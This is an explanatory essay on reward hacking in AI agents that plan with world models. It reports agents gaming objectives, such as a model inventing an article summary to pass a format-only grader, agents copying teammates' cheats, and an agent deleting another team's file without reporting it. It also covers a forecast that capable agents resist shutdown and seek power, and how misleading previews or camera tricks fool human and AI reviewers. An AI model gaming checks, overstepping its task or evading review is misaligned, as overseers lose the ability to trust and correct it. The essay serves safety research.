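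Suppose a robot with a poor reward proposes 100 plans, of which 10 are good, 80 are visible reward hacks, and 10 exploit errors in the model and look good in the preview. The owner catches 90 percent of the visible hacks and approves everything else. Of the 28 approved plans, 10 are good, 8 are hacks and 10 exploit the model. Review has raised both the share of good plans and the share that exploit the model from 10 to 36 percent. If the robot keeps proposing plans until the owner accepts one, the owner's approval becomes another selection step, which a plan with a misleading preview can pass.

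A model error can also hide a reward hack. A robot might plan to push toys under the sofa while its model predicts that they will vanish. Seo and colleagues saw a similar error in a driving model that had not been trained on collisions. When a crash was about to happen, the predicted video showed the other car disappearing. StressDream could not make this model show a crash, because StressDream can only find futures that the world model can generate.

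### Long plans, misjudged outcomes and the cost of review

Previews are often too short to show what a plan will lead to. The planner that Rahtz and colleagues used looked 100 steps ahead, which is less than two seconds of the game. They wanted to check the finished agent by watching it play whole episodes in the world model, but the predictions did not stay coherent long enough. Apples flickered in and out of view, and some scenes became a jumble of colours.

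A short preview is especially misleading if the planner also uses a value function. If covering the wall camera takes eight actions and the planner predicts only three, the preview shows the robot picking up a cloth, which looks like the start of cleaning. The planner may favour this plan because its value function estimates a high reward from later actions, which the preview does not show.

Reviewers can also misjudge an outcome they see in full. Reddy and colleagues note that people may not be able to evaluate decisions about public transport or a long course of drug treatment, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people do not recognise. In DROPJ's simpler setting, two people who judged the same clips disagreed on only 2 percent of the pairs that involved a safety problem, but on 23 percent of the others. These figures exclude pairs that either person skipped,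 and both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the model had hallucinated. If models hallucinate most in unfamiliar situations, reviewers will skip many of the clips most likely to show a new hack.

Mistakes about safety matter much more than mistakes about preference. DROPJ still worked when the researchers corrupted 60 percent of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but failed when more than 15 percent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

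When people rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation, before they know where its advice leads, it may learn to earn good ratings by making them too optimistic about a purchase. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using a world model to simulate what happens after the purchase, such as whether the product meets the buyer's needs, before people give their ratings. They no longer have to predict the outcome themselves, but their ratings then depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

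Reviewing every plan would be impractical for most robots. The agent in the 3D game made a new plan every 50 steps, or 18 times in a 15-second episode. The contractors averaged about 51 seconds per clip, so reviewing one episode would take about 15 minutes. A yes-or-no judgement would be quicker, but even at 8 seconds per plan the review would take over two minutes. StressDream is slower still, because it generates a new video at each of 10 to 20 optimisation steps and current models take several minutes per video.

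An AI reviewer would save people time but could make its own errors. Seo and colleagues report that StressDream's search sometimes raises the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video. A planner that needed such a model's approval could exploit similar errors.

### Checking the preview

One way to catch misleading previews is to run the chosen plan through a second world model that the planner did not use. In the example with 28 approved plans, 10 exploited the first model. If the second model exposed 8 of those, the share of good plans would rise from 36 to 50 percent. If it exposed only 2, the share would rise to 38 percent.

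The second model should therefore be trained on different data, so that it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first. It also has to not be used in the search, because a planner that keeps revising its plan until both models predict success will start to find plans that both overrate.

Engineers can also look at the plans the agent rejected. In one episode, Rahtz and colleagues saw their agent turn away from an apple in plain view. The planner had evaluated a plan to walk to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to the apple in the predicted images. From this, the researchers learned which part of the system to fix.

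A less demanding check is to let the robot carry out a few steps and compare the result with the preview. If the preview shows a glass standing still but the camera shows it starting to tip, the robot can stop and make a new plan. This catches errors in the model that a person watching the preview would miss. It does not catch reward hacks by a robot with an accurate model, because the result matches the preview. If the preview shows the robot covering a lens, the lens ends up covered as predicted, so the owner has to object to the plan when viewing the preview.

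The comparison also requires some warning before harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is almost nothing between a safe state and a broken cup. They suggest training the world model on dropped plastic cups instead, in the hope that its predictions will also hold for porcelain.

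## Whether an explicit model makes goals readable

Reviewing plans one at a time would matter less if people could read an agent's goal directly. Supporters of explicit world models make three related claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the objective is a separate part of the agent, which people can read and change. The second is that people can learn to understand the states inside the world model. The third, and most ambitious, is that engineers can use the model to prove that an agent will behave safely.

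### A written cost and a learned critic

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent with a separate objective in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent is a planner, and its cost module scores each predicted state s:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which the designers write and training cannot change. It is high for states the agent should avoid, such as being damaged. TC is the *trainable critic*, a network that learns from stored experience to predict future intrinsic costs. The agent looks for the actions with the lowest total cost.

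LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that the agent's behaviour does not drift as it learns. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds that this cost can include violations of hard-coded rules. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) points out that, because the cost function is known, the agent can calculate the cost of an imagined outcome without trying it.

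A separate objective has the practical advantage that people can change it without retraining the agent. If someone gives RoboJEPA a new goal picture, its next plan will aim for the new goal. A model-free policy also learns from a reward that people may have written, but it stops using that reward once training ends, so editing the reward has no effect until someone retrains the policy. However, a readable objective can still be a bad one. OpenAI's researchers knew how CoastRunners awarded points and still did not foresee that the boat would circle in a lagoon collecting them instead of finishing the race.

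LeCun's objective is also not entirely fixed, because another module, the configurator, can adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks and direct the critic towards a subgoal. Knowing what the agent is pursuing would therefore require understanding the configurator's settings too.

### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LeCun's design gives little reason to expect a controllable agent. Some of the costs LeCun suggests, such as hunger and pain, would give the agent reasons to resist people. For example, if the cost function penalizes a low battery, a capable robot has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging.

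LeCun also suggests rewarding the agent for joy in nearby humans, but nobody knows how to write that as code. Byrnes guesses that designers would ask people to rate video frames, train a network on the ratings, and freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost. Freezing the network would stop it from changing but would not make it easier to read.

The agent would then depend on the rating network to score scenes unlike those that people rated, and on the critic to estimate the costs of plans unlike anything in the agent's experience. Because the agent searches for low costs, it would tend to find plans that one of the networks scored wrongly. Byrnes imagines an agent that discovers that films of happy people lower its cost, then edits the films until strange textures lower it further.

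*My AGI Threat Model*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, describes a model-based agent whose planner chooses outcomes that a learned value function rates highly. The value function takes concepts in the world model as inputs, while the reward function takes whatever its programmers chose, such as a camera image or the state of a button. The agent could therefore assign a high value to the idea of altering its own reward function, even though the reward function has never scored that idea.

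Experience might not make the two functions match. If people penalise every lie they catch, the penalties fit both an aversion to lying and an aversion to getting caught. The agent might also attribute a reward to the wrong cause. Later, new concepts could change what its goals mean. For instance, a robot that values doing what its owner wants might learn that the owner wants contradictory things. An agent that understood its own learning process might also protect its current values, much as people leave their phones in another room to avoid the temptation to check Facebook.

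Byrnes expects that a capable agent of this kind could come to resist shutdown and seek power, because both would help with most goals. This forecast is about systems far more capable than today's planners. But learned values can already guide a plan more than the written objective does in planners with short searches, such as TD-MPC2, and the same would be true of LeCun's design unless the agent planned far ahead.

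### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal states, not raw images. Byrnes replied that this might help the rating network but would make labelling harder, since people would have to label states they could not interpret. Later training could also change what those states meant, as with rewards based on an agent's beliefs.

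Another comment proposed separate networks that translate the internal states into text. It also suggested updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up, perhaps with little change over any five-year period. An agent that learned this slowly would lose much of what makes a world model useful in unfamiliar places. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* collects replies to Byrnes and suggests changes to the architecture.

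LeCun argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, just as nobody solved the safety of cars or turbojets in one step. He expects reliability to come from continual refinement. Refinement is a reasonable way to fix mistakes in a written cost, which engineers can edit after a failure. It is less reassuring for a learned critic, because engineers might reproduce a failure without knowing which of the critic's parameters to change.

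Byrnes still sees some value in keeping the world model and the value function separate, because even if each consists of a trillion unreadable numbers, engineers know where each part is stored, what it does and how training updates it. Another commenter warned that these labels could mislead, because the value function might learn to make predictions and the world model might learn information about values. MuZero gives this worry some support, since its training adjusts the model, policy and value function together.

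### Reading the concepts in a world model

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues that a complete understanding of an agent's world model would be enough to align it, even if its plans and values stayed unreadable. People care about abstract things such as whether a room is clean, and designers currently have to approximate them with sensor readings. If designers could find the concept of a clean room inside a world model, they could use it to define the objective. Ruthenis proposes training a world model, interpreting it, and then building a separate agent that uses it to pursue the chosen concept.

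Ruthenis expects an agent's world model to be easier to read than its plans or values. One reason is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the structure of the world leads different systems to similar concepts as they learn to predict it. Another is that a capable agent would need to use the same knowledge for many purposes, which should encourage a consistent format. Anyone who worked out that format could then read the whole model at once.

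Ruthenis concedes that the evidence for a single store of knowledge is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower changed, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis is also less confident that people could read the particular futures an agent imagines, which a reviewer would need to judge a plan.

Several commenters disputed the argument. One objected that two agents with the same concepts can have very different purposes. Ruthenis agreed but replied that the designers would choose the new agent's purpose. The objection that a model can divide up the same facts in many ways is harder to answer. A model might contain several concepts that roughly match "clean room", or none, depending on how it was trained. If designers picked the wrong one, the new agent would again pursue a proxy.

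### What a model trained on reward can leave out

MuZero's training does not require its model to contain concepts that people use. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can still support good planning. They start from the *Bellman update*, which estimates the value of a state from what happens next:

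T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over the actions policy π might take and their possible outcomes. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update in every state for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

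Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 at every step while its camera shows no mess, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A clean room and a covered lens each have a value of 100 if they last. An accurate model predicts that dropping a cloth over the lens leaves the room dirty and the camera dark. A faulty model predicts that it leaves the room clean. The planner calculates the same value for dropping the cloth under both models, 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so it drops the cloth in either case. Even someone who could decode the faulty model perfectly would see a clean room. The reward is the same whether the robot cleans the room or covers the lens, so training a model only on reward and value doesn't require it to represent the difference.

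Grimm and colleagues prove that this freedom shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. In an environment with 10 states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 independent numbers. Their bound leaves at most 200 dimensions of freedom for a model that matches the true environment on four sufficiently different policies and five sufficiently different value functions. With ten such functions, no freedom remains, so the model must be exactly right. They see the freedom as an advantage, because a simpler model may support planning just as well. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training in the same way.

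A model trained like this can still learn recognisable features of its environment. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Its four-number internal state captured much of the relationship between the car's position and velocity, although its training targets came only from rewards. But the states the model predicted lay in a different region from those it encoded from real observations of the same trip. MuZero's training doesn't force the two to match, so a tool trained to interpret the encoded states might misinterpret the predicted ones.

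One remedy is to train MuZero with a decoder that turns its internal states back into images. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) did this for two board games and three Atari games, and the decoder had little overall effect on how well MuZero played. In Go, the decoded stones were accurate at first but blurry 20 moves ahead. The Atari images were worse. The ball was missing in Breakout, for example, and errors grew quickly beyond five steps, the length of the predictions used in training. Unfamiliar situations were also harder to decode than familiar ones.

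Training with the decoder pushed the model to keep visual details, so these images probably make an ordinary MuZero look more readable than it is. They also suggest that engineers can make such a model more readable without making it much worse at its task. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that similar training improved the model's fidelity and did not fundamentally change the role of planning.

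MuZero's model is imperfect even at predicting value. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) found that the model's errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as it predicted further ahead. They were also larger for sequences of actions that MuZero's policy was unlikely to choose. Without the policy's guidance, the planner failed completely in two of three tasks. MuZero usually avoids this problem because its policy steers the search towards familiar actions. A new reward hack would probably involve unfamiliar actions, for which the model's predictions are least reliable.

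### Finding information and checking that the model uses it

V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict numerical features instead of images. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes that this leaves no reconstructed image to inspect. Researchers instead train *probes*, small models that try to recover a known quantity, such as an object's speed, from a network's internal state.

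*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to study how V-JEPA 2 represents motion. In the early layers, probes could barely distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, but about a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 percent. The network spread the direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, unlike a physics engine, which keeps a compact list of positions and velocities. It also represented direction almost separately from whether an event was possible. The study covers only the part of V-JEPA 2 that encodes video, so it doesn't show how readable the model's predictions are.

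Designers can also build readability into a model. *Phys-JEPA* (2026), a forecasting method, trains one part of the internal state to match measured physical quantities and leaves the rest free. People know what the trained quantities mean, but a planner using such a model could still rely on the rest of the state.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) warns that even a successful probe may find information the model does not use. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) tested a JEPA model in a simulator of soft objects. When the researchers changed the action, the model's prediction changed much less than the encoded outcome did.

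*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) shows how little a probe can reveal about planning. It compared four working versions of LeWM on PushT, the block-pushing task. Linear probes explained 89 or 90 percent of the variation in the true state for all four versions, but the planners' success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent.

A better test is to change the model's internal state and see whether its predictions change too. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) did this with IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models used to train policies on Atari games. In Breakout and Pong, simple probes recovered the state of the game nearly as well as more complex ones. Interventions confirmed that the models used this information, with correlations above 0.95. This is good evidence that people can understand some world models. But the researchers already knew which quantities mattered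 in these simple games, and a loophole might depend on something that nobody thought to look for.

### When the camera is fooled

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center described a problem it called *eliciting latent knowledge*, which would remain even if a model contained all the right information. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's world model might represent the theft, but a decoder trained to reproduce the camera image would still show a diamond.

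People could train another network, a *reporter*, to read the model's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They would have to train it on cases where they believed they knew the answer. One possible reporter would output what the model represents about the diamond, and another would predict what a person watching the camera would believe. The two would give the same answers whenever people were right.

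If people mislabel some of the training data, training for accuracy would favour a reporter that predicts people's beliefs over one that reports the truth. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes from a cleaning robot's wall camera as clean or dirty, and in 10 of them a photograph of a tidy room fools them. The truthful reporter would disagree with those 10 labels, while the one that predicts beliefs would match all 10,000.

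Ruthenis's proposal faces the same difficulty. Designers who search a world model for the concept that best fits their labels might find "looks clean to a person" instead of "clean". They could add scenes in which they had placed a photograph in front of the camera and knew the true answer. That would help with photographs, but a capable planner might find a trick the designers had not thought of.

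### Proofs about a modelled world

A mathematical proof could cover every outcome that a model considers possible, whereas a preview usually shows only one. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a family of approaches called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
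- **A specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability, for example that a cleaning robot has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a glass within 1,000 steps. Engineers could also verify a model-free policy against a model they had built separately, because the model does not have to be part of the agent.

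The proof describes the model and may not hold in the real world. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most 0.0001 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that reality departs from the model can reach 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The real chance of a broken glass could therefore be almost one in ten, even if the proof correctly puts it at one in a million in the model.

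Engineers could require the proof to cover every environment within that margin of error, but the proof could then guarantee only about 9.5 percent. They would also need to know the margin, which is hard to establish for situations the robot has rarely met. Proposing plans until one passed would favour plans that exploit the model's errors, as it would with human review.

The safety specification can fail too. If it requires only that the camera show no mess, a verifier could correctly prove that a robot with a cloth over its lens meets it. A better specification would refer to the room itself, but then the world model would have to represent the room in terms people understand. That would require either solving much of the interpretability problem first or building the model by hand.

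*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but says they remain hard to build. It also describes turning some of an AI's learned knowledge into verified code. To illustrate the limits, it notes that a physicist can usually write a program for steering a rocket, but not one that captures how they recognise their own mother. Similarly, a cleaning robot might have verified code for moving its arm, while its ability to recognise a mess remained in a neural network.

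*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn a predictive model together with a simpler, symbolic version of it, so that engineers can write proofs about the symbolic version. It cites methods that measure the error this simplification introduces. The full combination is still a research proposal.

Work on language-model agents is closer to practical use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on formally verifying such agents' plans. Automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications usually produced valid notation but often got the meaning wrong, which could give false assurance. Only runtime monitoring, which checks an agent while it acts, had demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees covered one step or a short series of steps. Such a monitor could miss a hack that takes eight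 harmless-looking steps. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the agent complete its task safely.

A proof also has to start from an accurate description of the current situation. Yu (2026) concludes from a survey of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, or the way an agent carries out its actions. A robot with a perfect model of falling objects and a verified plan could still break a glass if its camera located the glass incorrectly.

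## Agents that contain a world model nobody built in

Even a model-free agent can learn during training how its environment responds to actions. This knowledge is called an *implicit world model*. If it is good enough, the agent could foresee loopholes much as a planner can, but its owner would have no predicted video to watch or written goal to change.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

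Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model.

In their theorem, a goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which is a certain state to reach or action to take. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

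The environment must have finitely many states, rules that stay the same, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state. Under these conditions, someone who can only set goals and watch the agent's choices can estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

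For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the model's error is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1, if the agent pursues goals of depth 51 without failing. If the agent does only half as well as possible, the limit rises to 0.14 at that depth and returns to 0.1 at depth 101. An agent that often fails must therefore still have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

The procedure has the agent choose between bets. Suppose a robot has some unknown probability of picking up a sock on each attempt. Its owner sets an either-or goal: turn left now and then succeed in at most 8 of 20 attempts, or turn right now and succeed in more than 8. A competent robot chooses the more likely alternative, so its first turn shows which one that is. The owner then repeats the test with other thresholds in place of 8. If the robot switches direction when the threshold is around 10, its chance of picking up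 the sock is about one half.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method for recovering world models on agents that had learned from random experience in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

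The guarantee is weak for rare events. With goals of depth 51 and no failures, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 can be as large as 0.006, six times the probability. So an agent could be competent without having learned about a loophole that depends on a rare event, such as an unusual simulator bug.

The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Suppose two buttons each turn on a light with the same probability. Always pressing the left one is optimal whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA also trains agents to optimise one step at a time, so the theorem does not imply that these agents contain a world model. They still could, especially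 if they began as language models.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, such as a robot with one camera, and to agents that choose partly at random. Random choices make the estimate less precise. In a fully visible environment, for the same transition with a probability of 0.5, goals of depth 51 and no failures, the error is at most about 0.18 instead of 0.1. The failure rate must also be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

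### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only agents that can pursue many different goals. The CoastRunners boat learned to collect points on one track, so it may have had no general knowledge of how boats move.

The theorem also does not show that an agent plans. A table that listed a good action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, and the procedure would recover an accurate model from it, even though the agent only looks up its answers. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it.

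People may not be able to read the model either. The procedure requires a list of the environment's states, which nobody has for a real home, and produces a table of probabilities for moving between them. It also takes the agent's goals as given, so it would not expose a goal the designers never intended.

The theorem concerns the true environment, but someone looking for mistakes an agent might exploit would want to know what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover those beliefs if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to them. This version assumes that the agent has a world model rather than proving that it does.

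They still see a use for the result in AI safety, because an extracted model could help people check the plans of an agent that understands its surroundings better than they do. The model would also become more accurate as agents got better at long tasks, where reward hacking is a greater concern. But they leave developing extraction methods for large systems to future work.

### Plans inside a model-free Sokoban agent

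Researchers have to look inside a model-free agent to find out whether it plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. One bad push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent is a type of network called a DRC, which runs three rounds of computation before each move. DRC agents have no explicit world model, yet they outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

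Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to predict, from the agent's internal state, the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

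The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's plans by altering its internal state to represent the short route as unused and the long one as its next move. In the network's last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8 percent of attempts for walking and 4.1 percent for boxes. The agent therefore relied on these representations when it acted. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, where the targeted changes worked in 56.2 percent of attempts and random ones in 31.5 percent.

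This is strong evidence that model-free training can produce planning, and that people can sometimes read and edit the plan. However, the case was favourable because each part of the network's internal state corresponds to a square on the board, and the researchers had guessed in advance which concepts to look for. Probes for a cleaning robot's route across the floor, for example, would not reveal a plan to cover its camera. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

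### Specification gaming in reasoning models

The most capable agents without a separate world model are reasoning models, which are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. They have learned from a lot of text about how software, offices and people behave, which could let them predict the results of actions they have never taken.

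Some evidence suggests that these agents can game an objective without practising first. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid environments for testing AI safety into text. Language models earned high visible rewards while doing worse on hidden safety objectives. They had no training on the text versions, so trial and error there cannot explain the result, but they might have read about the originals.

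In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied specification gaming across eight settings, two of which used coding problems of different difficulty.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link to a rating form more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a different product |
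| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of a missing article |
| Coding (easy and hard) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, known score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

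Every frontier model tested gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article file was empty and read the scoring script, which checked only the format and length of each summary. It then made up a summary that would pass. The model could predict this from the script without trying the summary first, much as a planner might.

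Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing four pairs of openly available models from before and after reasoning training. The later model gamed more in every pair. The relative increase ranged from 32 to 170 percent, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between about 13 and 27 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. Average gaming rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others. The training included many coding problems, which may have taught the models either specific hacks or a general style of reasoning that leads to hacks, but the researchers could not tell which.

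If gaming comes from working through the consequences of possible actions, models should game more when they reason for longer. The results only partly fit this prediction. All six models in this test gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no written reasoning as with any amount of it. On the sales task, more effort made the Claude models game less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro game more. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice a loophole and to decide against using it.

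### Finding a hack and choosing to use it

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an implicit world model. Reinforcement learning can change a model's habits, general ability and knowledge of consequences at once. Some of the earlier models in the four pairs could not get far enough in the harder settings, such as data entry, to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also did not measure how accurately the models predicted what would happen. A clean test would need two versions of a model that differ only in that accuracy, and it is not obvious how to make them.

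Some experiments separate the ability to find a hack from the tendency to use it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits. When asked to look for exploits of 13 new types, both models found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent.

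The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described an almost unwinnable game of noughts and crosses to three models and asked what they would do. With no further instructions, none of them proposed editing the game's files. When a prompt told them that they always found a creative way to win, they proposed it 63 to 81 percent of the time. The models might have behaved differently with real files, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar effect in a working data-entry task. Telling models to skip any task they could not complete brought gaming below 3 percent for every model except Grok, which fell to 7 percent. Neither instruction gave the models new information about how the files or the scoring worked.

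Other agents' behaviour also strongly affects whether an agent cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models working in teams. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. This could partly be because they learned that the cheat works. But most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected, which is hard to explain as foresight. An agent that chose its actions by predicting their reward should have learned from the label that the cheat would fail.

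### Reward-seeking in a reasoning model

A language model may also learn about its *grader*, the program or model that scores its answers. If it does, it can predict what the grader will reward and act accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this *reward-seeking* and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. This standard is looser than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it includes models that pursue the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

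They gave models new beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read the opposite. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (rate if the grader prefers loops)

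If one copy used comprehensions 90 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the gap would be 50 points. Setting the grader against another authority matters, since without that conflict a model might use comprehensions only because it had just read a lot about them or assumed that users wanted them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences among other authorities changed less and stayed near zero. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the upward trend on only some coding and alignment tasks. In one alignment test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept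 its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

The measure also gave the expected result on a model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. That model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The change was much smaller for a second, weaker reward hacker.

This experiment comes closer than the others to separating what a model knows from how it uses that knowledge. The researchers taught early and late versions of o3 the same things about the grader, so the growing gap probably reflects a change in how the model used those beliefs. The documents might have influenced the later versions more strongly, but then the gaps between other authorities should have grown too. The main result comes from a single training run.

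A toy experiment also suggests that some models respond to what an incentive means. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model was given a hint about which numbers would be rewarded. It followed the hint whatever the reward was called, unless doing so would have had a bad result.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can hack out of habit, for instance by marking every difficult test to be skipped, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes good behaviour is rewarded.

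### Cheating rates in December 2026

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of its results. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

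| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes more than exploiting a score. Faisal describes one example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

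These systems are all large language models that act as agents, and their developers do not describe them as planning with a separate world model. Yet the highest gaming rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Differences in training and ability can therefore have very large effects on gaming, even among systems with broadly similar designs. If one planner gamed its reward five times as often as one model-free agent, that would be weak evidence about world models unless the same team had trained both in the same way.

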